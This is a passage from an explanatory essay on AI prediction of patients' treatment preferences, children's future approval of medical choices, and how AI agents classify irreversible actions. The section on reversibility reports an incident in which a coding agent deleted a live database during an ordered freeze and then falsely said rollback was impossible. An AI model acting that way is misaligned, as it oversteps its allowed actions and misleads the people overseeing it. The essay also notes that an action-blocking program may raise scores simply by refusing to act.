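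*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review of dementia research, found that proxies had a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, with about half of the studies between 64 and 75. In one small experiment, all eight proxies who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard the disease described. Eight people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that some relatives predict wrongly because they can't picture the illness, even when they know the patient well.

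Evidence is mixed on whether discussing a person's wishes helps others predict their choices. Clayton and colleagues count five articles in which planning or discussing care was associated with better predictions. But they also include a survey of 2,750 couples, in which people whose spouses had discussed their wishes were less likely to be unsure of those wishes but no less likely to be wrong about them. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, draws the same conclusion from earlier research.

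Relatives may also be reporting their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) questioned 153 people in relationships for *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* and found that they expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. Predictions made this way fail when partners want different things, which is when a proxy most needs to know the patient's wishes.

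### Why a high score can mean little

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule that used only the patient's prognosis to predict her choice. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases. Relatives, who had known the patient for decades, had no measurable advantage and were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases.

Relatives also scored ten points higher here than in the 2006 review. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were easier, since many were about familiar situations such as a coma. So a computer that scores 70 per cent on one questionnaire may be better or worse at predicting choices than relatives who score 68 per cent on another. A fair comparison requires asking both the same questions about the same people.

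Even then, a high score may only mean that most patients want the same thing. A study of decisions after a stroke, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four choices, each involving tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Proxies were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall. For three of the choices, the published counts make it possible to work out how someone would have done by giving the most common answer for every patient:

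| Choice | Proxies right | Same answer for everyone | Patients with the less common preference whom proxies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot removal or tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Joining a standard trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

A person who had never met any of the patients could have beaten their relatives on all three. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

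kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. It was 0.18 for the first choice in the table, despite the 96 per cent accuracy, and −0.02 for the fourth choice, which was about a trial whose design adapts as results come in.

Reports of a predictor's accuracy should include at least two other figures: the share of patients who gave the most common answer, and the predictor's accuracy for everyone else. Most people want a clot-dissolving drug, for example, so a system that predicted this for every patient would usually be right, but a hospital could make the same prediction without AI.

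### What AI predictors have achieved

Starke and colleagues built the first working version of a machine-learning preference predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

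Comparing the model with the partners gives stronger evidence than comparing it with the old figure of 68 per cent, because the partners came from the same sample. But how useful 70.6 per cent accuracy is depends on how the answers divided. If 65 per cent of people wanted CPR, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time, and the model would improve on it by less than six points.

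Language models can instead learn from a person's earlier choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose 48 times between two treatments that differed in cost, expected survival, the chance of living a long time and limits on health. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. With only five examples its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than chance, and with ten it was 64 per cent. Further examples brought smaller gains.

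Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to human proxies, but no proxies answered these questions. Synthetic patients may also be more predictable than real ones. GPT-4 did best when the two treatments differed most clearly, which is when a family would need the least help. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

Another experiment suggests that the prediction method matters as much as the amount of personal information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how an individual would allocate a donated kidney, then asked them to predict that individual's other choices. The examples made little or no difference. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when respondents could also be undecided. The examples evidently contained enough information to predict the person's choices,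 but the language models did not use it. These were moral choices about strangers, though, and a person's views on who deserves a kidney may be more regular than her feelings about being put on a ventilator herself.

None of these systems used a person's emails or conversations with their family. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, June 2026) still described a predictor trained on one patient's own records as hypothetical. None of these experiments measured how accurately relatives judge a patient's wishes after seeing a prediction, which is the accuracy that affects the patient if relatives keep the final say.

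### Using a preference once the system knows it

A system that is given a patient's values must still use them when giving advice. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two clinical cases, each time adding a different patient statement, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated their recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

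All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, which is 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible move. (Basu also gives 3 to 7 per cent, but that does not match the article's own index.) When the patient's statement implied a direction, each model's ratings moved that way in 62.5 to 100 per cent of cases.

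The models' starting points differed more. When the patient had expressed no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. In these two cases, a hospital's choice of model could therefore affect the advice more than anything the patient said.

Nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved. If only one treatment makes medical sense, good advice might hardly change with the patient's values. Basu also ran each case only once and relied on the models' ratings of themselves. The experiment does show that a sentence acknowledging the patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected the advice. Making GPT-5.2 list the values before it reasoned did not help. Making it score each treatment against them raised the number of moves in the right direction from four to five out of eight, on a single case.

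### Whether the patient would give the same answer again

All the figures for relatives and predictors are based on answers about imagined situations, since a patient in a coma can't say what she wants. But healthy people often underestimate how well they would cope with disability, and many who become disabled accept treatments they once expected to refuse.

Some people also base their treatment preferences on mistaken beliefs. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. A model trained on such answers can predict them accurately and still be wrong about what people would choose if they knew the odds.

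People also change their minds. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients with a life expectancy of six months or less whether they preferred care to prolong life or care for comfort. After a month, 81 per cent gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 68 per cent never changed their answer, and those who did moved in both directions. Healthier people's preferences may be more stable. In Granada, 86 per cent of 85 people aged 65 or over kept the same preferences for 18 months, according to *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013).

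*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis all seemed to play a part. Earlier reviews, including *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), supported the assumption that end-of-life preferences are stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra object that those reviews relied on older studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

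Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed their answer even once, so their result makes prediction look harder than it is. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their answers, but a patient who changes her answer may later change it back. A proxy needs to know how likely the original answer is to hold on the day of the decision, and the one-month figure from the cancer patients comes closer to measuring that.

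It also gives a rough ceiling. A predictor that perfectly reproduced those patients' first answers would have matched 81 per cent of their answers a month later. If a predictor is right about the first answer only 70.6 per cent of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who changes, its accuracy a month later is

0.706 × 0.81 + 0.294 × 0.19 ≈ 0.63

The second term covers patients who change to the answer the AI had wrongly predicted for them. The two figures come from different people and questions, so 63 per cent only illustrates how quickly the errors add up.

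Perhaps the cancer patients' real preferences never changed and some of them answered inconsistently. To produce 81 per cent agreement, each answer would have to match the real preference about 89 per cent of the time, since 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 is roughly 0.8. Even a predictor that knew everyone's real preference would score only 89 per cent against a single answer. Whether the preferences changed or the answers were inconsistent, a sensible target is in the eighties, so a score of 70 per cent is less poor than it looks beside 100.

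A predictor could exceed 81 per cent if it had data on what had happened to the patient since and could predict how she would respond. It would at least need the date of each of her statements. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, warns against a "frozen self", in which a system presents outdated values as current ones. The paper recommends recording the date of each update.

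Nearly all this evidence is about medical treatment near the end of life. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment to save or sustain life. Owen's daughter wants to know whether her father would sell his house. Even if a program can predict his view of CPR, that doesn't show it can predict his choice about the house.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Accuracy scores also count every mistake equally. Ahmad points out that if a system wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, following that prediction can end her life, whereas doctors and relatives can review the opposite mistake later.

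Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients would want resuscitation and 400 would refuse it. One predictor is wrong about 50 of the 600 and 250 of the 400. Another is wrong about 250 of the 600 and 50 of the 400. Both are 70 per cent accurate, but a hospital that followed the second would withhold resuscitation from five times as many people who wanted it.

Ahmad proposes penalising the graver mistake more heavily during training. A hospital could do something similar when it uses a prediction. Let *p* be the chance that the patient would refuse, and suppose that wrongly withholding treatment is *w* times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding is better on average only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which means

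*p* > *w* / (*w* + 1)

If wrongly giving treatment and wrongly withholding it are equally bad, a predicted chance of refusal above 50 per cent is enough to justify withholding it. If wrongly withholding it is four times as bad, the prediction has to reach 80 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, 90 per cent. This requires a well-calibrated predictor, meaning that about 80 in every 100 patients given an 80 per cent chance of refusing would refuse, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

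The value of *w* is a moral judgement on which patients differ, so a system that uses one value for everyone makes that judgement for them. Treatment that doctors can stop can still harm a patient while it lasts, and a woman who dreads weeks on a ventilator may think that being kept alive against her will is the worse mistake.

### Groups with different error rates

A predictor's average accuracy can hide a group for whom it hardly works. If it is right for 72 per cent of a majority that makes up nine tenths of patients, and for 52 per cent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 70 per cent.

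Human proxies show some differences of this kind. In one study that Clayton and colleagues include, wives predicted their husbands' wishes more accurately than husbands predicted their wives' (74 per cent against 69). The gap was wider for questions about Alzheimer's disease (70 per cent against 59). In another study, spouses predicted more accurately than adult children. In a third, where families had done little planning, Black proxies tended to err towards too little treatment and white proxies towards too much. However, *I Wish I Knew* concludes from earlier research that proxies' accuracy does not vary significantly with demographics, so these differences may not hold generally.

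Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of mistrust of medicine and different views about dying. A model trained on those records could learn to predict a patient's wishes partly from her race. Forcing it to recommend such orders equally often for every group would be no better, since it would override real differences in what people want. A more useful check would compare predictions with what members of each group say they want, and measure each kind of mistake separately.

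Data for that check are scarce. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most studies of whether older people's preferences change involved white participants in North America or Europe. A predictor that looks reliable in those studies could still predict poorly for patients elsewhere.

### Why the results do not yet apply to young children

All of these experiments compare a prediction with an answer from someone old enough to give one. At four, Ines has no view about what she will want at sixteen, so a predictor has no view to recover. Murali and colleagues excluded studies of children.

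The information that helps predict adults' choices is also missing or misleading for young children. An adult's past treatment decisions reveal something about him, but a four-year-old's medical record mostly reflects what her parents chose, as do her address, school and religion. A model trained on such records might predict her parents' choices very well, but not necessarily hers. Her own likes and fears are evidence, though nobody has shown how much they reveal about the adult she will become.

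In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider using predictors to support best-interests decisions. For a child, that could mean predicting what will frighten or please her this week. A nurse can check that prediction within days, while the forecast Ines's parents want would take twelve years to check.

A proper test would enrol young children whose families had already decided to postpone an operation that could safely wait. Researchers would store everything known about each child at four, then have the parents and an AI system each predict what she will want at sixteen. They would ask her at that age, before any surgery. They would mainly compare the predictions with always predicting the most common answer, and would report errors in each direction and for each group. The study would still leave out families who chose early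 surgery, whose children might have grown up to want something different from the children in the study.

The AI system would be long out of date by the time the answers arrived. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the original records and having newer systems make new predictions, provided those systems saw nothing recorded after the child turned four. It would be quicker to study adults whom researchers have followed since birth. Researchers could ask them about choices that nobody made for them in childhood, and test whether records from their first few years predict their answers any better than knowing what most people say.

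## Does later approval show that the choice was right?

Suppose such a test went well, and an AI system could give Ines's parents good evidence that at sixteen she will be glad they had her finger removed. They would still have to decide how much her future approval should count. Wilkinson and colleagues raise this question about a proposed Paediatric Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P5, which would extend the adult predictors to children by forecasting what a young patient will want later in life. It would combine data from large populations with things the child has written, said or chosen. An adolescent could also answer its questions directly, which an unconscious adult cannot do.

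Nobody has built a P5. Its proposers expect it to be most useful for adolescents who do not yet have full capacity but will. They doubt it would help much with very young children, partly because so much may still happen to them.

### Hannah Jones

The example of Hannah comes from the real case of Hannah Jones, an English girl who developed leukaemia at four. During her chemotherapy, doctors found that she also had heart muscle disease. At thirteen, after nearly a dozen operations, she refused a heart transplant. "I've had too much trauma," she said in an interview quoted in CBS News' *Sick Girl Picks Home Over Heart Transplant*. According to *Trust decides against legal action to force girl to receive heart transplant* (Dyer, 2008), she persuaded the local health trust that she was competent and knew what she was refusing, and the trust decided not to try to force her.

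The following summer her kidneys suddenly stopped working, and she signed a consent form for the transplant, the Birmingham Post reported. She explains in The Christian Institute's *Teen who changed her mind over heart returns to school* that without it she "wasn't going to get much of a longer life" and that she wanted to see more of the world.

At eighteen she said, "I'm glad I changed my mind at the time I did". She was glad of a transplant she had chosen, so her approval doesn't show that adults should have overruled her at thirteen. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the freedom to refuse may have helped her to reconsider, and that forced surgery might have hardened her opposition. If a P5 had predicted in 2008 that she would come to approve of a transplant, it would have been right, but perhaps only if nobody had used the prediction to overrule her.

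### Being glad of a choice and making it

Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish two questions about a choice made for a child. The counterfactual question is what the future adult would decide if she could come back and make the choice herself. The endorsement question is whether she will be glad of the choice somebody made for her.

The answers can differ. Suppose a six-year-old girl has an operation with a one-in-five risk of killing her, and it goes well. At thirty, she is glad her parents agreed to it. But if she could go back and decide without knowing the result, she might refuse because the risk was too great. Substituted judgment depends on the counterfactual question, but most of the evidence researchers can collect later concerns the endorsement question, because the people they interview already know how things turned out.

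### When a choice creates its own approval

Some choices change the person who will later judge them. A preference is self-reinforcing if choosing either option makes the person more likely to prefer that option later. This can happen when an adolescent makes a decision part of her identity, which is one disputed explanation of why most children who start puberty blockers go on to take hormones. A preference is self-negating if choosing either option makes the person more likely to wish for the other. This is plausible when every option has serious drawbacks and the patient experiences only the drawbacks of the one she got.

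Permanence may itself encourage acceptance. Time describes a study of 45 patients who had recently had a colostomy, which leaves a person with an external pouch for the contents of the bowel. Doctors had told some of them that surgeons would reconnect the bowel within months, and others that the change was permanent. The researchers concluded that people adapt badly to a situation they think is temporary, because they hold out for something better. They had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, so other differences between the patients may have contributed to the result. But if the researchers are right, an irreversible choice has an unfair advantage in any survey of later approval, because people who can still change their situation have more reason to stay dissatisfied with it.

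Adaptation has limits, though. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found in *After Adversity Strikes* that people with new disabilities expected their wellbeing to improve more than it did. A proxy cannot assume that a child will come to terms with whatever happens to her.

Later approval may not show which of two choices is right. Suppose researchers randomly assign children like Ines to early surgery or to waiting, and ask them at thirty whether they approve. Of those who had surgery, 80 per cent approve, as do 75 per cent of those who waited. An adviser trained only on the surgical patients would correctly tell Ines's parents that she will probably approve of surgery if she has it, while one trained only on the others would correctly tell them that she will probably approve of waiting if she waits.

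Comparing the groups doesn't settle the matter either, because very different populations can produce the same two figures:

| What the adult would approve of | If many have firm preferences | If few have firm preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Either choice | 55% | 75% |
| Only surgery | 25% | 5% |
| Only waiting | 20% | 0% |
| Neither choice | 0% | 20% |

In both columns, 80 per cent would approve of surgery and 75 per cent of waiting. If many have firm preferences, surgery disappoints 20 per cent of children, all of whom would have approved of waiting, and waiting disappoints 25 per cent, all of whom would have approved of surgery. Waiting is then better on average if operating wrongly is more than 1.25 times as bad as waiting wrongly. If few have firm preferences, nobody who regrets surgery would have been happy with waiting, so surgery is better on average however bad a mistaken operation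 would be. No survey of approval can show which column is right, because each child lives through only one of the two choices. Researchers would learn more by also measuring outcomes such as pain and how well the hand works, which depend less on whether a person has made peace with her past.

### Adults who had surgery as children

Real surveys are usually less informative than this imaginary trial because nobody assigns the operation at random. In the European survey by Bennecke and colleagues, 351 people across all diagnoses responded to the statement that they would have been better off without their early surgery. Of these, 71 per cent disagreed, most of them strongly, and 14 per cent agreed. That is substantial evidence against the claim that most patients resent having had surgery. But the statement was about having surgery at all, so someone who disagreed with it may still wish she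 had decided on it herself at fifteen.

*Long-term Outcomes of Feminizing Genitoplasty in DSD*, a study of sixty women from a single centre, reports even higher figures, with 89 per cent preferring surgery in childhood and 97 per cent satisfied with the results. All of the women had undergone surgery, so the study did not include the views of anyone who had gone without it.

People do not always favour the age at which they had an operation. *Long-Term Evaluation of Patients Undergoing Genitoplasty due to Disorders of Sex Development* covers 96 people who had surgery as children, 133 who had it as adolescents and 33 who had it as adults. In the adolescent group, 74 per cent thought their surgery had come late, as did 78 per cent of the adult group. Self-reinforcing preferences can't explain that, and it is evidence for operating earlier. However, a follow-up of surgical patients leaves out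 anyone who reached adulthood without surgery and decided against it.

A lack of complaints can also be mistaken for approval. *Deferring surgical treatment of ambiguous genitalia into adolescence* recounts that supporters of early genital surgery once thought a child who had it in infancy would forget it. Patients began to challenge the practice only in the 1990s, when some reported reduced sensation and difficulty having intercourse. An AI system trained on earlier hospital records would have had few complaints to learn from.

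### Who is missing from the answers

Doctors who treat very premature babies have to judge whether a life with severe disability would be good for the child. In *Differences in Preferences for Neonatal Outcomes*, Saigal, Stoskopf and colleagues (1999) compared their judgements with those of young people and parents. They interviewed 742 people in Canada: 100 neonatologists, 103 neonatal nurses, 264 adolescents aged twelve to sixteen, and 275 of their parents. Of the adolescents, 140 had weighed a kilogram or less at birth.

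Each participant rated four or five imaginary health states using the standard gamble. In this method, an interviewer asks the participant to choose between living in the health state for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or death. If the participant finds the two equally attractive when the chance of full health is 70 per cent, the state is given a value of 0.7. Participants could also rate a state as worse than death, and 64 per cent of the professionals and 45 per cent of the parents did so for at least one state.

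The adolescents rated life with the most severe disabilities more highly than the professionals did. But according to a summary of the research, *Parents and health care professionals don't always agree*, they rated life with milder disabilities lower than either the professionals or the parents did. The interviews give doctors good reason to doubt their own sense of which lives are worth living, although rating an imaginary life is different from saying whether you are glad that doctors saved yours.

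Many of the people whose views matter most can never take part in a study of later approval. *ADHD among young adults born at extremely low birth weight* followed a group of 397 babies born in Ontario between 1977 and 1982. Only 179 left hospital alive, and 13 of those died later. As young adults, 142 provided data, while seven others had impairments that kept them from completing the assessments. Even if all 142 had said that they were glad to be alive, their answers would have covered only about 36 per cent of the babies. Any baby who died after weeks on a ventilator bore the burdens of treatment without getting the life that was supposed to justify them. A proxy cannot learn from survivors' gratitude how much weight to give those burdens.

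More recent research has not filled this gap. *Values and Preferences of Preterm Infants' Health Outcomes* (Ringsten, Färnqvist and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies with 4,613 participants and found that parents and people born prematurely valued survival above other outcomes, while professionals valued it less when disability was likely. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence very low, and fewer than half of the studies included anyone born prematurely. Their evidence that adults born prematurely feel grateful for treatment comes from interviews with eleven people, none of whom had a severe cognitive impairment.

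Researchers can get answers much sooner from adults who lose capacity only temporarily. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers patients whom hospitals in ten European countries had admitted against their will. After three months, interviewers reached 1,353 of them, about two thirds, and 63 per cent of those approved of their admission. The figure for all patients would be about 42 per cent if every missing patient disapproved and about 75 per cent if every missing patient approved. Among those interviewed, approval was 58 per cent for patients who had received forced medication and 65 per cent for the rest.

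Some patients in such a survey have not regained capacity. For *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, Owen, David and colleagues drew on 350 consecutive admissions to a psychiatric hospital, assessed patients' capacity on arrival, and asked them a month later what they thought of decisions made for them. PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* reports that patients who had regained capacity were likely to approve and that the others were less likely to. Recovery may have let them see that the treatment had been right, but they were also the patients who had got better. Counting only the views of patients with capacity leaves out many of those whom treatment failed, which by itself raises the approval rate.

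### Whether a future self has any authority

Even an accurate forecast of what Ines will want would not be a decision by Ines. An adult who has lost capacity once had the authority to decide for herself, and had good reason to hope that others would later respect her wishes. But the adult Ines and her values do not exist yet. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a future self therefore cannot have the authority to decide for the present child. In Hannah's case, appealing to that authority would be circular, because adults would be overruling a girl on behalf of a woman who would exist only if they overruled her.

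This is compatible with Feinberg's right to an open future, because other people can owe it to the future adult to leave a choice for her even though she has no power to decide now. Many places ban tattoos and some cosmetic surgery before eighteen and then leave the decision to the individual. Waiting would still have a point if P5 were accurate, because acting on its forecast would deny the future adult what Enoch called sovereignty.

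When a choice can't wait, a forecast can help a proxy judge the child's best interests. The future adult will know how she coped with a scar or a disability, and her values will affect how much each result matters to her. A forecast that a boy would physically resist every treatment session is also relevant, because holding him down would itself harm him. But later approval is only evidence about a child's welfare, and it can be mistaken. A woman who wrongly believes that most vaccines are harmful may be grateful that her parents refused them, even though the refusal was bad for her.

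It is hard to say how accurate a P5 would have to be. Using a predictor for adults can be justified if it is more accurate than relatives, who are trying to answer the same question. Parents and doctors who decide for a child are instead trying to do what is best for her, so there is no comparable accuracy rate against which to judge a P5 that is right 80 per cent of the time.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider a more modest forecast for patients who will never have capacity, such as whether a young woman with a cognitive impairment who is refusing an operation now will later be unhappy that she did not have it. They conclude that such forecasts should have no formal role. That seems too strict, because a good carer already asks whether a decision will upset the patient next year. A proxy could learn something about the woman's welfare from the forecast, even though it would not represent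 her autonomous choice.

### Regret and the right to be wrong

If a young person is very likely to regret a decision, Wilkinson and colleagues count that as a reason to oppose it, though not a conclusive one. Other writers they cite judge the decision by whether she was well informed and had thought it through when she made it. On this view, people have a "right to be wrong", and later regret does not show that anyone should have prevented the decision.

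The disagreement matters most for patients who can decide for themselves. Hannah convinced the trust that she could. If the trust was right and she had the same rights as an adult, nobody could have operated on her without her consent, even if a P5 had predicted with certainty that she would change her mind. But some courts have refused to let adolescents turn down blood transfusions even though they appeared to have capacity.

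The right to be wrong applies only to decisions about one's own life, so a proxy cannot appeal to it. Ines's parents cannot defend a bad decision about her finger by saying that they were entitled to make a mistake. Her likely regret should therefore count for more if they decide for her when she is four than if she decides for herself at sixteen.

But it would be dangerous to build an AI system to minimise regret. If Hannah had died at thirteen, she would never have regretted refusing the transplant, so an adviser that scored options only by expected regret would have given her death the best possible score. An adviser built to maximise later approval would favour keeping patients alive through almost any suffering as long as the survivors were grateful, and would favour choices that shape children into adults who approve of them. Builders would have to design the system to value the child's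 life and experiences directly, and to treat her later opinion as one source of information about them.

Showing the forecast to the young person is less controversial than using it to overrule her. Hannah could have learned that she would probably come to want the transplant, and then decided for herself. But seeing a forecast might change a patient's decision. She might consent because it predicted that she would, or refuse more firmly because she resented the suggestion that she didn't know her own mind.

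In a statement quoted in the Birmingham Post, the health trust recognised that Hannah's views might change with her condition and said that anyone could change their mind at any time. She could reverse her refusal as long as she was well enough for surgery, so adults could respect it and still keep the offer open.

### Which later age should count

Hannah refused at thirteen, consented at fourteen and was glad at eighteen. If someone's views change this quickly, the builder of a P5 has to choose the age at which to predict her preferences. Eighteen is the natural choice if the aim is to imitate substituted judgment, because that is roughly when the child becomes an adult who can decide for herself. But if future selves have no authority, there is no special reason to use her view at eighteen rather than a later one. Wilkinson and colleagues mention alternatives, including the values she will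 hold longest, her most stable values, and her view near the end of her life.

Later values are not always better. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his wealth to a revolutionary cause but knows that in middle age he will care more about comfort. If he later regrets the gift, that doesn't show he was wrong to make it.

People's assessments of their own lives also change well after eighteen. *Health-related quality of life from 20 to 32 years of age* (Berdal, Wollum and colleagues, 2022) followed Norwegians who had weighed no more than 1,500 grams at birth. On a scale where the population average is 50, their ratings of their physical health fell by about four points between twenty and thirty-two, and of their mental health by about three. Ratings in a comparison group born at term stayed roughly stable. Of the original 121 babies, 33 had died soon after birth, and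 only 45 people took part at thirty-two. Those who chose not to take part were more often men and had been born earlier and lighter. A study that stopped at twenty would have missed the fall in ratings, though a lower health rating is not the same as regret.

For Ines, sixteen matters because she can then make the decision herself. If her operation could not wait, no single birthday would matter in that way, and a forecast of her view at eighteen would cover one moment in a life that might last eighty years. Her parents would need to know how her view was likely to change over those years, and they would also have to consider the years of childhood before anyone could ask her.

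## Can AI agents recognise what cannot be undone, and who should approve it?

Hannah and her doctors knew that she could still change her mind. An AI agent is often much less sure which of its actions it can undo. Asking it to keep options open, or to wait before an irreversible step, assumes that it can recognise such a step. That is easy with a scalpel but harder with software, where the commands to delete a file and to cancel a booking can look almost the same, even though the file may sit in a recycle bin for thirty days and the booking may go to somebody else within a minute.

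### Five levels of recovery

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting AI agents' actions into five levels, each with a suggested limit on how freely the agent may act.

| Level | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1 | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
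| R2 | A further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved in advance |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone, though a person may authorise it |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is responsible already has the authority to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. If Owen's agent deletes his address book by mistake, a backup may be all he needs. But a backup won't help if the agent emails the address book to a stranger, because nobody can make the stranger forget it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme therefore puts sending content to outsiders at R4, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards.

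*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes, but counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Whether a correction is good enough depends on what the email said and who read it, so a label on the "send" command can't settle the question. The paper also proves that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the user's new instructions, it can't fully satisfy them, however well it plans. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it is still a reason for agents to hold off on irreversible steps.

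### Whether the labels are right

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, the commands agents use to read files, change databases or send messages. They rated 333 as R0, meaning the tools change nothing, and 115 of the remaining 203 as R4.

AI helped to draft these labels, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of information. Only 75 ratings matched the original label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included 31 tools labelled R1, the level at which an agent may act first and tell the user later, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. The review doesn't show that the new ratings are right, because Sufi approved suggestions from an AI in batches for 139 of the 148, and no independent reviewer took part.

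Tool makers' own labels have problems too. The standard behind these tools lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for an action that can be mostly reversed for a fee. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the makers' labels into their own levels, 118 of 481 disagreed with the registry. Ten tools that the registry treats as irreversible were classed as having no effect.

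Even a correct label can mislead if it ignores what happens after the mistake. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved original. The restoration worked every time, but it also erased the second writer's work. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged. Similarly, in a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. If Owen's agent restored Monday's list of bank payments, it could delete the care bill his daughter added on Tuesday.

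The tests used small files and databases created for the purpose, with edits made one after another. They show how recovery can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The labelling software doesn't make backups or restore anything itself, so an R1 label is only as reliable as the backup system someone else has set up.

Agents can also be wrong about whether their mistakes can be undone. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. By his account, it then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. He got his data back because he noticed the loss, doubted the agent's claim and knew what to try.

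Waghmare and Sufi stress that a reversible action is not necessarily harmless. An agent that turns off Owen's heating on a January night can turn it back on in the morning. If the action were labelled only by its effect on the thermostat, it would count as restorable, even if Owen had spent the night in hospital with hypothermia.

### A score instead of a level

A single R2 label covers both a refund that loses 5 per cent and one that loses 40. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead. Before an agent changes anything, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It relies on a list, written by a person, of what reverses each action and how confident that person is. For a step that only partly makes up for the action:

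step score = confidence × (1 − loss)

An exact reversal loses nothing, so its score equals the confidence that it will work. A step scores 0 if it is irreversible or has effects outside the system. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the list's author is 90 per cent confident that a refund will go through. With the loss set at 10 per cent, the score is 0.81 and the agent may go ahead, but at 20 per cent the score is 0.72 and the program blocks the purchase.

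The researchers tried this with six language models in three simulated customer-service settings. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline bookings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse in the retail setting, plausibly because the program blocked returns and exchanges that customers wanted.

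The search for an undo path may not have helped even with the airline. In a further test on one model, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program, so the improvement may have come simply from refusing to act. The task scores also do not measure how much harm the program prevented.

### Acting on the wrong record

Both methods rate the action, but an ordinary action can be a serious mistake if the agent applies it to the wrong person's record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent may act only if it has dealt with every assumption behind the request. It can do this by confirming the assumption from the records, getting the user's answer to a question about it, or telling the user about it while the action can still be undone.

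Their tests included a request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight when two reservations were in that name. They ran this and 15 similar tasks on 36 older models, varying what the search showed:

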